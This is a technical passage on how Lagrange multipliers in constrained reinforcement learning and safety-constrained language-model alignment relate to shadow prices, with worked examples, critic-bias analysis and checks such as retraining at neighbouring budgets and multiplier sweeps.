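The exact sensitivity inequality holds for λ*, but an approximate version holds for any λ. Call the largest value of J_R − λ(J_C − d) over all policies the dual value at λ. If it exceeds v(d) by at most ε, the steps that proved the exact inequality now give

v(d′) ≤ v(d) + λ(d′ − d) + ε

A settled run meets the condition if its cost equals the budget and no other policy beats its penalised reward, J_R − λJ_C, by more than ε.

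Tightening the budget by δ therefore loses at least λδ − ε. For changes smaller than ε/λ, this bound is negative and so uninformative. This is a problem because a shadow price describes the effect of small changes.

The inequality still limits how wrong λ can be, because it holds for every d′. Suppose the frontier has constant curvature κ, so that

v(d′) = v(d) + λ*(d′ − d) − (κ/2)(d′ − d)²

Substituting this into the inequality gives

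(λ* − λ)(d′ − d) − (κ/2)(d′ − d)² ≤ ε

The left side is largest when d′ − d = (λ* − λ)/κ, where it equals (λ* − λ)²/(2κ). So

|λ − λ*| ≤ √(2κε)

The square root makes this a weak guarantee. In the running example (reward 20x − x², cost x, a budget of 4 and λ* = 12), κ is 2 and the best reward is 64. A gap of 1% of that reward, 0.64, allows any λ from 10.4 to 13.6, an error of up to 13%. A gap of 10% allows any λ from 6.9 to 17.1. To know the price to within 1.3%, the gap must be at most 0.01% of the reward, which few people training neural networks could expect to achieve.

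The price can be wrong even when the reward is the highest the budget allows. Suppose λ is 10.4 and the agent is at x = 4. Its best response is x = 4.8, but moving there would raise its penalised reward by only 0.64, and a noisy optimiser may miss an improvement that small. If it does, the agent stays at x = 4, where its cost equals the budget, so λ also stops changing and remains 13% too low.

The same gap distorts λ less where the frontier is straight. For the warehouse robot at d = 20, where the true shadow price is 2, λ stays between 1.92 and 2.08 with a gap of 1% of reward.

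Each update to λ uses the measured violation as the slope of the dual function, which is exact only when the policy is the best one for the current λ. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) proves that the violation at a local maximum of the Lagrangian approximates this slope, so λ still moves in roughly the right direction. The error depends on how far the local maximum falls short of the global one, and more updates to λ do not reduce it.

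*Learning Samples Importance* (2026) proves an approximate sensitivity result for a different setting, in which a model learns to predict a multiplier for each data point, including new ones. The model must be flexible enough to approximate λ* but simple enough to learn from the available data. It is a second source of error, because the multipliers it predicts can be inaccurate even if the policy is perfect.

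### Why a moving multiplier leaves the policy behind

Part of the reason that policies lag is that λ keeps changing what they should maximise. If a critic estimates future penalised reward, every update to λ makes its estimates out of date. Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2023), in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, recommend training one critic for reward and another for cost, then combining them with the current λ:

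V = V_R − λV_C

If separate critics estimate reward and cost, a change in λ alters only the weights, and both estimates stay valid. With one constraint, Tabas and colleagues show that using separate critics can reduce the critic's mean squared error from one step to the next by up to the variance of λ times the average squared cost per step. If λ has a standard deviation of 2 and the average squared cost is 0.25, the reduction is up to 1. In a simulation with two agents, separate critics also led to a safe policy sooner.

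RCPO (Tessler et al.) uses a single critic for the penalised reward, so the critic's estimates lag behind when λ changes. This mostly delays training, because the estimates can catch up once λ stops changing.

### A steady multiplier around a poor policy

Training can also stop at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a very different policy would be better. The multiplier then settles at the value that makes this policy meet the budget. That value may be too high, too low or correct, depending on what is wrong with the policy. The table lists three different faults the running agent could have.

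| Fault | Reward at cost x | Reward at the budget of 4 | λ at rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20x − x² | 64 | 12 |
| Misses a bonus worth 20 | 20x − x² − 20 | 44 | 12 |
| Earns half as much at every cost | 10x − x²/2 | 32 | 6 |
| Wastes the first 2 units of cost | 20(x − 2) − (x − 2)² | 36 | 16 |

The agent that misses the bonus earns 31% less than the best reward, yet its multiplier is exactly right. The other two agents earn similar rewards, 32 and 36, but one multiplier is half the true price and the other is a third too high. A low reward is therefore a sign that λ may be wrong, but we can't tell from it whether λ is too high or too low.

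A steady λ is no evidence that the policy is globally optimal, because the quadratic penalty that damps oscillation works just as well around a mediocre policy as around the best one. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a strong enough penalty gives each locally optimal policy an "absorbing area", where the updates to the policy and λ keep shrinking.

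The multiplier itself may push the policy into a poor solution. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) trained teams of agents to fight battles in the video game StarCraft, with a cost for losing units. Their program standardises reward and cost advantages separately, so the two have equal weight when the multiplier is 1. With the multiplier fixed at 5, the agents avoided combat and won no battles.

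Avoiding combat may be the best response to such a high penalty. But if a learned multiplier overshoots to that level only temporarily, agents that have stopped fighting may stay passive after the penalty has gone, because they no longer experience victories. They also lose no units, so λ would fall to zero, and someone reading the log could conclude that safety requires no sacrifice in reward.

### The true frontier and the attainable one

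The frontier v(d) gives the reward of the best policy that exists at each budget. A training procedure with a particular algorithm, network and amount of computing time can reach only some policies. Its attainable frontier gives the reward it achieves at each budget, and the slope of this frontier can differ from that of v(d). For the agent that wastes 2 units of cost, the attainable slope at a budget of 4 is 16, while the true slope is 12.

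A company that plans to retrain the same system under a stricter budget needs the attainable slope. If its agent keeps wasting 2 units, tightening the budget from 4 to 3.9 will lose about 1.6 units of reward. A regulator setting one budget for every developer has more use for the true slope, because other developers may have better algorithms and the company's own may improve. The difference in level also matters to the company. Its agent earns 36 where 64 is possible, so better training could gain 28 units of reward without using any more of the budget, but the multiplier doesn't measure this potential gain.

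If the only limitation is that the network cannot represent every policy, the two prices are close when the network is flexible. If restricting the policies to those the network can represent lowers the dual value by at most ε at every λ, then by the earlier argument the two optimal multipliers are within √(2κε) of each other. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) proves a bound of this kind, in which the squared distance between the multipliers is at most twice the error in dual value, divided by the curvature of the dual function. In the running example that curvature is 1/κ, so the two formulas agree.

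The attainable frontier may also not be concave, even when the true frontier is. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) proves that the optimal multiplier is a slope of the dual optimum as the constraints change. That slope can differ from the slope of the best attainable reward, as with the robot that could not randomise. Shmueli and Shperberg, whose agents choose actions separately, therefore use the multiplier only as a training signal and make no claim that depends on a zero duality gap.

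Local optima can even cause jumps in the attainable frontier, because training may converge to a different optimum under a stricter budget. Suppose training finds the efficient policy at a budget of 4 but the wasteful one at 3.9. The reward then falls from 64 to 34.4, a loss of 29.6, whereas the first run's multiplier of 12 predicts a loss of 1.2. Retraining at neighbouring budgets would expose the jump, which cannot be detected from the first run's log.

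### A biased cost estimate gives the price of another budget

In the cases so far, the agent's measured cost was correct on average. Some programs instead update λ from a critic's prediction of cost, which can stay too high or too low for the whole run.

Suppose the estimate equals the true cost plus a constant error b. The multiplier stops changing when J_C + b = d, so the agent's true cost settles at d − b. A constant does not change the gradient of the cost, so the policy still responds correctly to λ. The multiplier is therefore the correct price for a budget of d − b. In the running example, the agent settles at a cost of 5 with λ = 10 if the estimate is 1 too low, and at a cost of 3 with λ = 14 if it is 1 too high.

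The price error depends on the shape of the frontier. If the frontier has constant curvature κ, the price error is κ times the error in cost. On a straight stretch there is no price error, but near a corner a small error in cost can change the price threefold, as in the warehouse robot example.

Errors that grow with the cost are harder to interpret because they also change how the policy responds to λ. The table compares a constant error with a critic that estimates the cost at 80% of its true value.

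| Cost used to update λ | Critic's error | True cost at rest | λ at rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's estimate | 1 too low | 5 | 10 |
| Critic's estimate | Reports 80% | 5 | 12.5 |
| Real episodes | 1 too low | 4 | 12 |
| Real episodes | Reports 80% | 4 | 15 |

In the second row, the agent exceeds its budget by a quarter. λ is close to 12, the correct price for the intended budget, but only by coincidence. The price at a cost of 5 is 10, and λ must be a quarter higher because the critic understates the cost of every action. In the last row, the agent complies perfectly, but λ is 25% too high for the same reason.

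### Why cost critics tend to guess too low

The most common bias comes from choosing between noisy estimates. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 8 or 12 with equal probability. If the policy picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate is 8 three times out of four. It therefore averages 9, which is below the true cost even though the estimates for each action average 10.

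A critic also learns from its own predictions for later steps, so its errors accumulate. An underestimate of 0.01 at every step adds up to 1 with a discount factor of 0.99. Wu and colleagues argue that the problem is worse for off-policy methods, which reuse data from earlier policies, because the critic must evaluate a policy that did not generate its data.

To test this, they trained SAC-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm. At intervals they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared its average discounted cost with the critic's prediction. On both example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy often exceeded the limit.

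Wu and colleagues point out that cost estimates must be more accurate than reward estimates. A reward critic can be far off and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly, but the update to λ compares the cost estimate with a fixed limit. They add that even a slight error can make λ completely wrong, because the best λ for a fixed policy jumps from zero to infinity when the policy's cost crosses the limit. This seems too pessimistic for ordinary training, where λ moves gradually and the policy responds. In the running example, a constant underestimate of 0.1 changes the settled price only from 12 to 11.8.

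The bias also affects on-policy methods. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared cost estimates from the PID Lagrangian method and another on-policy method with the average cost of 1,000 episodes. Both methods consistently underestimated cost in several environments. In Stooke and colleagues' original PID method, λ responds to real episode costs, so a biased critic would distort the policy's response to λ without distorting the budget, as in the last two rows of the table.

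### Remedies and their effect on λ

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots that see through a camera and cannot observe everything relevant. Earlier work had set λ from the average prediction of a cost critic. They call bias in this critic "doubly important", because the critic both guides the policy and determines λ. In their experiments, the bias was large enough to prevent the robots from learning safe policies, and standard corrections did not help. They therefore updated λ from the real, undiscounted cost of each training episode.

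This makes λ respond to the right budget, but the policy still relies on the critic, so a proportional error can distort the price. It also does not ensure that λ settles. On DoggoGoal1, a task for a four-legged robot, the final cost was slightly over the limit. Tripling the multiplier's learning rate made the robot much safer and reduced its reward. This would not have happened if both runs had settled around the same policy, so at least one of the two final multipliers was probably not a price for the intended budget.

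Real costs can also mislead in off-policy training, because the agent may explore with a riskier policy than the one it is learning. If exploration adds 1 unit of cost, the learned policy settles 1 unit under its budget, and λ is the price of that stricter budget.

Wu and colleagues instead made the critic pessimistic. Their method, CAL, trains several cost critics and uses their average estimate plus k times the standard deviation, both to train the policy and to update λ. In most tasks k was 0.5. At that value, if the average is correct and the standard deviation stays at 2, the estimate is 1 too high, so the running agent would settle at a cost of 3 with λ = 14. The critics' estimates tend to get closer together as training continues, which would bring λ back towards 12. λ could therefore fall for much of a run while the true price stays the same.

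However, pessimism doesn't guarantee an overestimate. On PointButton2, where costs are rare, CAL's estimate was not above the true cost early in training. CAL also includes a quadratic penalty, with a strength of 1,000 on two of the robots. At that strength, an estimate just 0.01 over the limit adds 10 to the penalty on the policy, so the stored λ alone could be far below the price.

Gao and colleagues add an artificial cost to states that resemble dangerous ones the agent has visited. While the added cost is active, λ is the price of the combined cost, not of the original one. Their formula shrinks the added cost as training continues, so the distortion should fade.

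*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents COX-Q, a method whose critics predict a distribution of future costs. On robot speed-limit tasks, COX-Q discards the lowest predictions before averaging, which raises the cost estimate. The cost limit was 5 per episode, but the trained policies had test costs close to zero. If λ had settled, it was therefore the price of a budget near zero rather than 5.

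On navigation tasks, discarding predictions slowed learning, so they kept all of them and updated λ from an estimate of the average cost in the worst cases. The critics' bias converged to zero, while all the methods used for comparison were too conservative or unstable. But even with an unbiased critic, limiting the average cost in the worst cases is stricter than applying the same limit to the average cost overall, so λ is not the price of the average-cost budget. They also found that costs were underestimated early in training, and concluded that this underestimation is the main obstacle when costs are rare, more so than exploration.

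In Shmueli and Shperberg's method, the policy learns almost entirely from episodes that a learned simulator generates. SafeDreamer, an earlier method of this kind, also set λ from simulated costs. Shmueli and Shperberg set it from the costs of real episodes, so λ responds to the actual limit even if the simulator is wrong. Their program also standardises the cost advantages, so λ would not change if the simulator underestimated every cost by 20%. The error would still affect the price, because converting λ to a price involves dividing by the standard deviation of the simulated cost advantages. That standard deviation would be 20% too low, so a true price of 12 would come out as 15.

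Their experiments also show that the critic is not always the cause of a poor multiplier. On a continuous-control task with a tight limit, the learned multiplier rose too slowly and the agents exceeded the limit. With the multiplier fixed at parity and the same kind of simulator, the agents met the limit and earned as much reward. They also met the limit when the learned multiplier's step size was increased tenfold, but they earned less reward.

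## Checking a multiplier against measured reward and cost

A training log alone can't confirm that λ is the correct shadow price. λ can be wrong even when it is steady, seeds agree closely and the cost meets the budget. Relying on λ therefore requires a second estimate that doesn't come from the multiplier update. Depending on the problem, this estimate can come from solving the problem exactly, computing the dual from samples, retraining at neighbouring budgets or sweeping over fixed multipliers.

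### Exact prices for small problems

If a CMDP has finitely many states and actions and its transition probabilities are known, a linear program gives the exact price. The dual of the program over occupancy measures is to choose a value V(s) for every state and a multiplier λ ≥ 0 that

minimise Σ_s μ(s)V(s) + λd

subject to V(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a)V(s′) for every s and a

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s. The constraints keep V(s) at or above the best penalised reward obtainable from s. For a fixed λ, the smallest possible total is therefore the maximised Lagrangian, and minimising over λ as well gives λ*.

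Each of the warehouse robot's three policies is a single choice, so the program has one V. With a budget of 20, it minimises V + 20λ subject to V ≥ 0, V ≥ 60 − 10λ and V ≥ 100 − 30λ. The solution is λ = 2 and V = 40. The total, 80, is the best reward within the budget.

At a corner of the frontier, a solver returns only one of the valid multipliers. Two further programs find the whole range by holding the total at its minimum and computing the smallest and largest λ that still achieve it. At a budget of 10, these are 2, the shadow price for loosening the budget, and 6, the shadow price for tightening it.

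The program over occupancy measures has one variable for each pair of state and action. A robot on a 50 × 50 grid with 8 headings and 5 actions needs 100,000 variables, which is manageable. Adding one obstacle that moves around the same grid multiplies this by 2,500, to 250 million. A coarser grid would reduce the number, but the resulting shadow price would be for a robot with coarser vision and movement.

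The exact solution is mostly useful for testing code. An engineer can run the full training program, including its normalisation and multiplier update, on a small environment with a known shadow price and compare the learned multiplier with that price. In the factory example from the economics survey, this kind of comparison showed that a multiplier of 1.40 should have been 1.20. A program that passes this test could still fail on the real task, where the policy is much harder to optimise.

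### An explicit dual for language models

Some language-model problems have a dual that can be estimated without training a policy at all. Training a model from human preferences usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, measured by KL divergence and weighted by a coefficient β. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, show that adding a safety constraint to this problem gives a dual function with a closed form. With a cost c and a budget d, it is

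D(λ) = λd + β E_x[ ln E_y exp((r − λc)/β) ]

The outer average is over prompts x, and the inner one is over responses y from the reference model. The best policy for a given λ is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp((r − λc)/β) and the results rescaled to sum to one.

The slope of D is the budget d minus the average cost of this reweighted model. So λ* is the multiplier at which that average cost equals d, or zero if the cost is already within the budget without a penalty. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, point out that raising λ never raises this cost, so a binary search can find λ*. They call λ* a "shadow price for harmfulness".

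For example, suppose the reference model has two equally likely responses to a prompt. The harmless one has reward 0 and cost 0, and the harmful one has reward 2 and cost 1. With β = 1 and a budget of 0.2, the reweighted model must give the harmful response 20% of the time. This requires e^(2−λ) = 0.25, so λ* = 2 + ln 4 ≈ 3.39.

But the reward lost per unit of budget is only 2, since each unit of probability moved to the harmless response loses 2 units of reward. The other 1.39 comes from the KL penalty, because a stricter budget moves the model further from its even split. λ* is the price in reward minus the KL penalty. Someone who wants the price in reward alone can calculate it from the same samples. When λ rises slightly, the reweighted reward falls by Cov(r, c)/β per unit of λ, and the cost falls by Var(c)/β. Hence

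reward lost per unit of cost = Cov(r, c) / Var(c)

with both terms computed within each prompt under the reweighted model and then averaged over prompts. This is the slope of a regression of reward on cost. In the example it is exactly 2.

The variance also gives the rate at which the price changes with the budget, −β/Var(c). In the example the variance is 0.16, so tightening the budget from 0.2 to 0.19 should raise the price by about 0.0625, close to the exact increase of 0.064. The price changes smoothly because the KL penalty removes the corners where the price would be ambiguous. With one constraint, λ* is unique as long as responses to the same prompt differ in cost.

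### Predicted and measured safety

Huang and colleagues tested the dual on a language model with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with existing models of helpfulness and safety. For each of eight required improvements in safety, from −1.4 to 5.4, they computed λ* and predicted how much safer a model trained with that multiplier would be. They then trained the models and measured their safety on separate prompts. The predictions were good, and the trained models nearly met the constraints.

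This confirms the relation between λ and safety, but a shadow price also depends on the loss in helpfulness. They found that models trained with larger multipliers were safer and less helpful, but they did not compare the ratio of these changes with λ. Their published trade-off curve uses the same score models as the dual, so this check looks possible. It would also need the KL divergence of each trained model, because λ* includes the KL penalty.

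The same 128,000 scored responses can provide shadow prices for many budgets and values of β. Training is the slow step, at about 15 hours per model on one graphics card, and computing the price doesn't require it. For a problem with this structure, there seems to be little reason to read the price from a training log instead.

The calculated λ* can still be wrong in several ways. Huang and colleagues found that it was too high when they used fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict constraints. A likely reason is their small β of 0.1. At that value, a response whose penalised reward is 1 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight, so the average for a prompt depends almost entirely on its best response. With few samples, the best response sampled is often less safe than the best one the reference model could produce. The estimated reweighted cost is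 then too high, and the search raises λ to compensate. The number of prompts mattered less, and λ* stabilised at about 600 prompts for reasonably large safety margins.

The score models also only approximate what people prefer. Huang and colleagues prove that small errors in the scores cause only small losses in the objective and in safety, but the theorem does not bound the error in λ*. In the standard preference model behind such scores, the units are log-odds of preference, so a difference of 1 means that annotators prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. One multiplier in the experiment was 0.75, which would be 0.75 units of helpfulness (including the KL penalty) per unit of safety. An organisation that cares about the number of harmful answers would have to convert this into more concrete units.

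Chittepu and colleagues use the dual without training the model any further. They estimate λ* on a small set of prompts, then use r − λ*c to choose among responses at deployment. They treat λ* as exact for methods that score complete responses, such as Best-of-N. That seems too strong for Best-of-N, because λ* is the right price for the reweighted model, whereas Best-of-N samples N responses and always takes the one with the highest score. In the two-response example, λ* = 3.39 makes the harmless response score higher, so Best-of-N gives the harmful one only when every sample is harmful. That happens 25% of the time with two samples and 6% with four, compared with a budget of 20%.

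For methods that steer the model one token at a time, Chittepu and colleagues call the multiplier a heuristic, because the exact rule would require averaging over every possible continuation. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), whose method also steers a model during generation, identifies two obstacles to finding the exact solution: solving for λ* iteratively takes too much computation while a user waits, and the optimal action-value function, which predicts the final outcome of each choice, is unavailable.

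### Retraining at neighbouring budgets

Most robot tasks have neither a small state space nor a closed-form dual. The most direct check is then to train at two budgets and compare the results. If the settled policies have average rewards R₁ and R₂ and average costs C₁ and C₂, the converged sensitivity is

(R₂ − R₁) / (C₂ − C₁)

This is the slope of the secant, the straight line through two points on the frontier. The denominator should be the difference in measured costs, because a run may miss its budget. Suppose the running agent (reward 20x − x², cost x) trains at budgets of 3 and 4, but the first run settles at a cost of 3.2. The rewards are 53.76 and 64. Dividing their difference by the budget change of 1 gives 10.24, while dividing it by the cost change of 0.8 gives 12.8, the correct slope between the two policies.

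When the price is estimated by retraining at two budgets, the spacing h between them trades bias against noise. A wide spacing averages the slope over a long stretch of frontier, while a narrow one amplifies the noise in the rewards because their difference is divided by a small h. On a frontier with curvature κ, the secant from d to d − h overstates the price at d by κh/2. If the reward has standard deviation σ across seeds and each budget gets n seeds, the standard error of the secant is σ√(2/n)/h, ignoring noise in the cost. The table shows both errors for the running example at a budget of 4, where κ = 2 and the price is 12, assuming σ = 5.

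| Budget reduction h | Bias | Standard error, 10 seeds | Standard error, 40 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.1 | 22.4 | 11.2 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 1 | +1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | +2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | +4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

With ten seeds, a reduction of 0.1 gives an estimate too noisy to use, even though it looks closest to the definition of a shadow price. The mean squared error is smallest when the reduction is h = (8σ²/(nκ²))^(1/4), which is about 1.5 here with ten seeds. The bias and the standard error are then both 1.5. Halving the total error takes 16 times as many seeds and a reduction half as large.

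Measuring a secant on each side is better. On a concave frontier, the secant on the tighter side is at least as steep as the price, and the one on the looser side is at most as steep. With h = 1, the running example gives slopes of 13 and 11. Because the two slopes are biased in opposite directions, they bracket the true price, and more seeds are needed only to reduce the noise in each slope. At a corner, the bracket includes both one-sided prices.

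Sometimes the secant slope is smaller below the budget than above it, which is the wrong order for a concave frontier. For the agent that earned x² at cost x, the slope is 7 between costs 3 and 4 and 9 between costs 4 and 5. If the difference is too large to be noise, the attainable frontier is not concave there, so λ* may not equal its slope. Training may also have found a good policy at one budget and a poor one at another.

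Noise in cost and noise in reward partly cancel in the slope estimate if seeds that use more of the budget also earn more reward. With a price of 12, a standard deviation of 0.4 in cost along the frontier produces a standard deviation of 4.8 in reward without making the slope any less certain. The standard error should therefore be calculated from the spread of R − S × C across seeds, where R and C are a seed's reward and cost and S is the estimated slope. This requires each seed's reward and cost, but papers often publish only the two averages and their separate standard deviations.

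Starting each new run from the policy already trained at d would save computation. It would probably also keep training near the same local optimum, so the secant would measure the reward lost by slightly adjusting the existing policy. If each run started from scratch, the secant would measure the reward a company would lose by training a new system under the stricter budget.

### A sweep of fixed multipliers

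An engineer can fix λ instead of setting a budget, train a policy, record its reward and cost, and repeat this for many values of λ. Because λ stays constant during training, it cannot oscillate, and there is no initial value whose effect must fade. The results can also be used to test whether λ behaves like a price.

Suppose policy A is optimal for λ_A and policy B is optimal for a larger multiplier, λ_B.

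1. Since A is optimal for λ_A, R_A − λ_A C_A ≥ R_B − λ_A C_B.
2. Since B is optimal for λ_B, R_B − λ_B C_B ≥ R_A − λ_B C_A.
3. Together these give C_A ≥ C_B and, if the costs differ, λ_A ≤ (R_A − R_B)/(C_A − C_B) ≤ λ_B.

The secant between two policies must therefore lie between their multipliers. In the running example, λ = 10 gives a cost of 5 and a reward of 75, and λ = 14 gives a cost of 3 and a reward of 51, so the secant is 24/2 = 12. The argument holds even if the frontier is not concave, and it works for any set of policies as long as training finds the best one in the set for each multiplier. If a secant falls outside the two multipliers by more than the noise allows, either the units are wrong or at least one policy is not optimal.

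When each policy is only within ε of optimal, the limits widen by ε/(C_A − C_B) on both sides. Neighbouring points in a fine sweep have similar costs, so this margin can be large. Comparing points further apart is more informative.

Reaching a specific cost with a sweep is difficult where the frontier is straight. No fixed multiplier reliably gives the warehouse robot a cost of exactly 20, because its two routes tie at λ = 2. The sweep still gives the correct shadow price, because the secant between the slow route and the fast one has a slope of 2.

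### Eight frontiers from Safety-Gymnasium

The largest sweep of this kind is probably by Spoor and colleagues, who published a revised version in March 2026. It covers eight tasks. In four, a simple robot navigates around hazards (PointCircle1, PointGoal1, PointButton1 and PointPush1). In the other four, robots with jointed bodies run as fast as possible under a speed limit (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant).

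The sweep took 2,000 of the 2,480 runs. Its 25 multipliers were spaced logarithmically, each about 21% larger than the one before. The other 480 runs compared three ways of setting λ: the basic update (called gradient ascent, or GA), a PID update, and a fixed multiplier chosen from the sweep to suit the cost limit. Each method was run with ten seeds at each of two cost limits per task, 10 and 25 for navigation and 25 and 400 for running. Each run lasted 35 million steps, or 1,750 rounds of data collection, and return and cost were averaged over the last 5% of training.

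The slopes of the resulting frontiers varied between tasks and along the frontier of a single task. Spoor and colleagues use PointCircle1, PointButton1 and Hopper as examples of three distinct patterns. Because a result at one cost limit may not hold at another, they recommend testing every task at limits from regions with different slopes. For HalfCheetah and Ant, they suggest limits of 5 and 400.

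An earlier version of the study described the frontiers of the four navigation tasks as almost straight. On a straight frontier, a secant has no bias however far apart the budgets are. The revised description makes widely spaced budgets harder to justify when measuring a shadow price.

In the revised study, whether GA or PID did better depended on the task and the limit. The earlier version's results at a limit of 25 give some idea of the differences. On PointCircle1, the best compliant returns were nearly the same (47.0 for GA and 47.8 for PID), but after first reaching the limit, the agent exceeded it 45% of the time with GA and 17% with PID. On PointButton1, GA had the higher return (5.2 against 4.2) and slightly fewer violations. On PointGoal1, the PID runs never got down to the limit, yet their multipliers moved more smoothly than GA's, so judging convergence by the smoothness of λ would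 have favored the failed runs.

These results reflect the settings more than the two rules. The derivative gain was zero, so the "PID" update was actually PI. Its integral gain was 0.0001, while the GA learning rate was 0.035, 350 times as high. With a steady violation of 25, the integral term takes 400 updates to rise by 1, while plain gradient steps at the GA rate would take two. Matching the integral rates might have changed the results considerably.

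Even after a compute-intensive sweep, the fixed multipliers did not always give the intended cost. On PointCircle1, the multiplier chosen for a limit of 25 produced an average cost of 4.75. Spoor and colleagues attribute a large miss at this limit to smoothing in the estimated frontier. A nearly straight stretch of the frontier could also explain it, because a tiny change in λ can then change the cost a lot. Either way, a multiplier read from a fitted curve needs a new run to check that it gives the intended cost.

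The measured frontier also depends on the algorithm. Repeating the PointCircle1 sweep with SAC-Lag, using five seeds, produced a frontier with a different shape, and PPO-Lag achieved the better trade-off. At least one of the two curves therefore lies below the true frontier for this task, and each curve's slope is a shadow price for its own training method.

### Why the swept multipliers are not slopes

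The sandwich inequality can't be tested on these 25 multipliers because they are in the wrong units. Spoor and colleagues used the gradient-norm scaling from Stooke's group in every run, so λ must be multiplied by the gradient ratio β to give a price.

With this scaling and a fixed multiplier, if the program knew the gradients exactly, reward and cost would balance at λ = 1 whatever the shadow price. Every multiplier below 1 would therefore send the running agent to x = 10, which gives the best reward without a budget, and every multiplier above 1 would send it to x = 0. The sweep would find only the two ends of the frontier.

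The published sweeps contain intermediate costs. Noise in the gradient estimates presumably explains much of this, and unfinished training may explain some of the rest. The points are still measurements of return and cost, so the secants between them are meaningful. But the multiplier reported with each point identifies the point more than it measures a shadow price, and converting it to a shadow price would require the β that the program used in that run.

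### Slopes calculated from the published results

The GA runs at limits of 10 and 25 are enough to roughly estimate the converged sensitivity on the navigation tasks. Spoor and colleagues do not report the following slopes, which are calculated from their published table of returns and costs.

| Task | Secant slope, return per unit of cost |
|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.99 |
| PointButton1 | 0.27 |
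| PointCircle1 | −0.06 (standard error about 0.35) |

At these rates, reducing the cost by 15 units would lower the return by about 15 units on PointGoal1 and about 4 on PointButton1. The two tasks have different rewards and typical returns, so the smaller loss does not mean that safety matters less on PointButton1.

The slope for PointCircle1 is negative, which is impossible for a true frontier, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.75 to 0.63, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Since the true price can't be negative, the data are compatible with any price from zero to about 0.6. That range is wide enough to include the estimate for PointButton1.

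Estimating the slope more precisely would take many more seeds. With costs 15 apart, a standard error of 0.35 in the slope corresponds to a standard error of about 5 in the difference between the returns, which implies a standard deviation of about 12 across seeds. Reducing the slope's standard error to 0.05 at the same spacing would take 49 times as many seeds, or 490 at each limit. Moving the limits closer together would increase the standard error. At 5 units apart, ten seeds at each limit would give a standard error of about 1.05, which is larger than the slope on PointGoal1.

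The running tasks are less suitable for this calculation because their limits are 375 apart. A secant between them would average the slope over most of the range that the study recommends splitting up.

With gradient scaling, a logged multiplier near 1 would match the slope of 0.99 on PointGoal1 by construction, so comparing the two would be a poor test. PointButton1 would be a better one because its slope is far from 1, but someone would first have to convert the multiplier with β.

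Spoor and colleagues write that they know of no earlier work that systematically characterises how λ behaves in practice. They compare the returns and costs that each update achieves, but do not establish whether the logged multiplier agrees with the slope of the frontier. The direct comparisons with a known answer described so far use much smaller problems: a factory problem that can be solved exactly and a classifier trained on iris flowers. So there is currently little evidence that a multiplier from a large neural-network run is a good estimate of the shadow price. Logs that record λ, return and cost for every seed may already contain much of the data needed to test this.

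### Reporting a price

An engineer who wants to publish a shadow price can combine these checks. The order matters because extra runs are useful only if the first ones have stabilized.

1. Convert λ into reward per unit of cost, using the scaling in the code that ran. Record the conversion factor at every update, because it can change during training.
2. Confirm that the average cost over the final stretch equals the budget. If it is steady at another value, report the price for that cost instead. If it is clearly below the budget and λ is still positive, look for noise or a multiplier that is still falling.
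3. Average the applied multiplier over whole cycles, from one peak to a later one, and give the average reward and cost for the same window.
4. Repeat the runs with a different η_λ and with λ₀ both at zero and well above the expected price. If the high and low starts do not meet, the runs are too short.
5. Train at one tighter and one looser budget, and compute a secant on each side from measured costs. Choose the spacing from the noise across seeds.
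6. Report an interval that covers both secants and their standard errors, along with the budgets, the number of seeds and the training method.

Suppose the running agent's program divides reward advantages by a standard deviation of 3, and its multiplier averages 4.1 over whole cycles at a cost of 4.0. The converted price is then 3 × 4.1 = 12.3. Changing the learning rate and the starting value gives prices from 11.8 to 12.9. With 40 seeds at each of the budgets 3, 4 and 5, the secant slopes are 13 and 11, each with a standard error of 1.1. The range from two standard errors below 11 to two above 13 is 8.8 to 15.2, so the engineer could report a price of about 12, with an interval of 9 to 15.

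The interval is much wider than the spread of the multipliers, as is typical with an independent check. The multipliers agree closely because they come from the same program, with the same conversion and perhaps the same weaknesses in the policy. The secants are noisier but don't depend on the conversion.

In the study by Spoor and colleagues, one run took about 23 processor core-hours. At that rate, the 120 runs in this example would take about 2,800 core-hours, compared with 5,750 for a full sweep of one task. Using ten seeds per budget would reduce the total to about 700 core-hours, but it would double the standard error of each secant to 2.2 and widen the interval to roughly 7 to 17.

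If the converted multiplier falls outside the interval, the pattern across budgets can help explain why. A multiplier that is a third of the measured slope at every budget probably has a missing conversion factor. One that hardly changes while the slope changes a lot suggests gradient scaling or a cap. A multiplier that moves towards the slope as training gets longer needs more updates. Until the engineer has found the cause, the secants should be reported as the shadow price.
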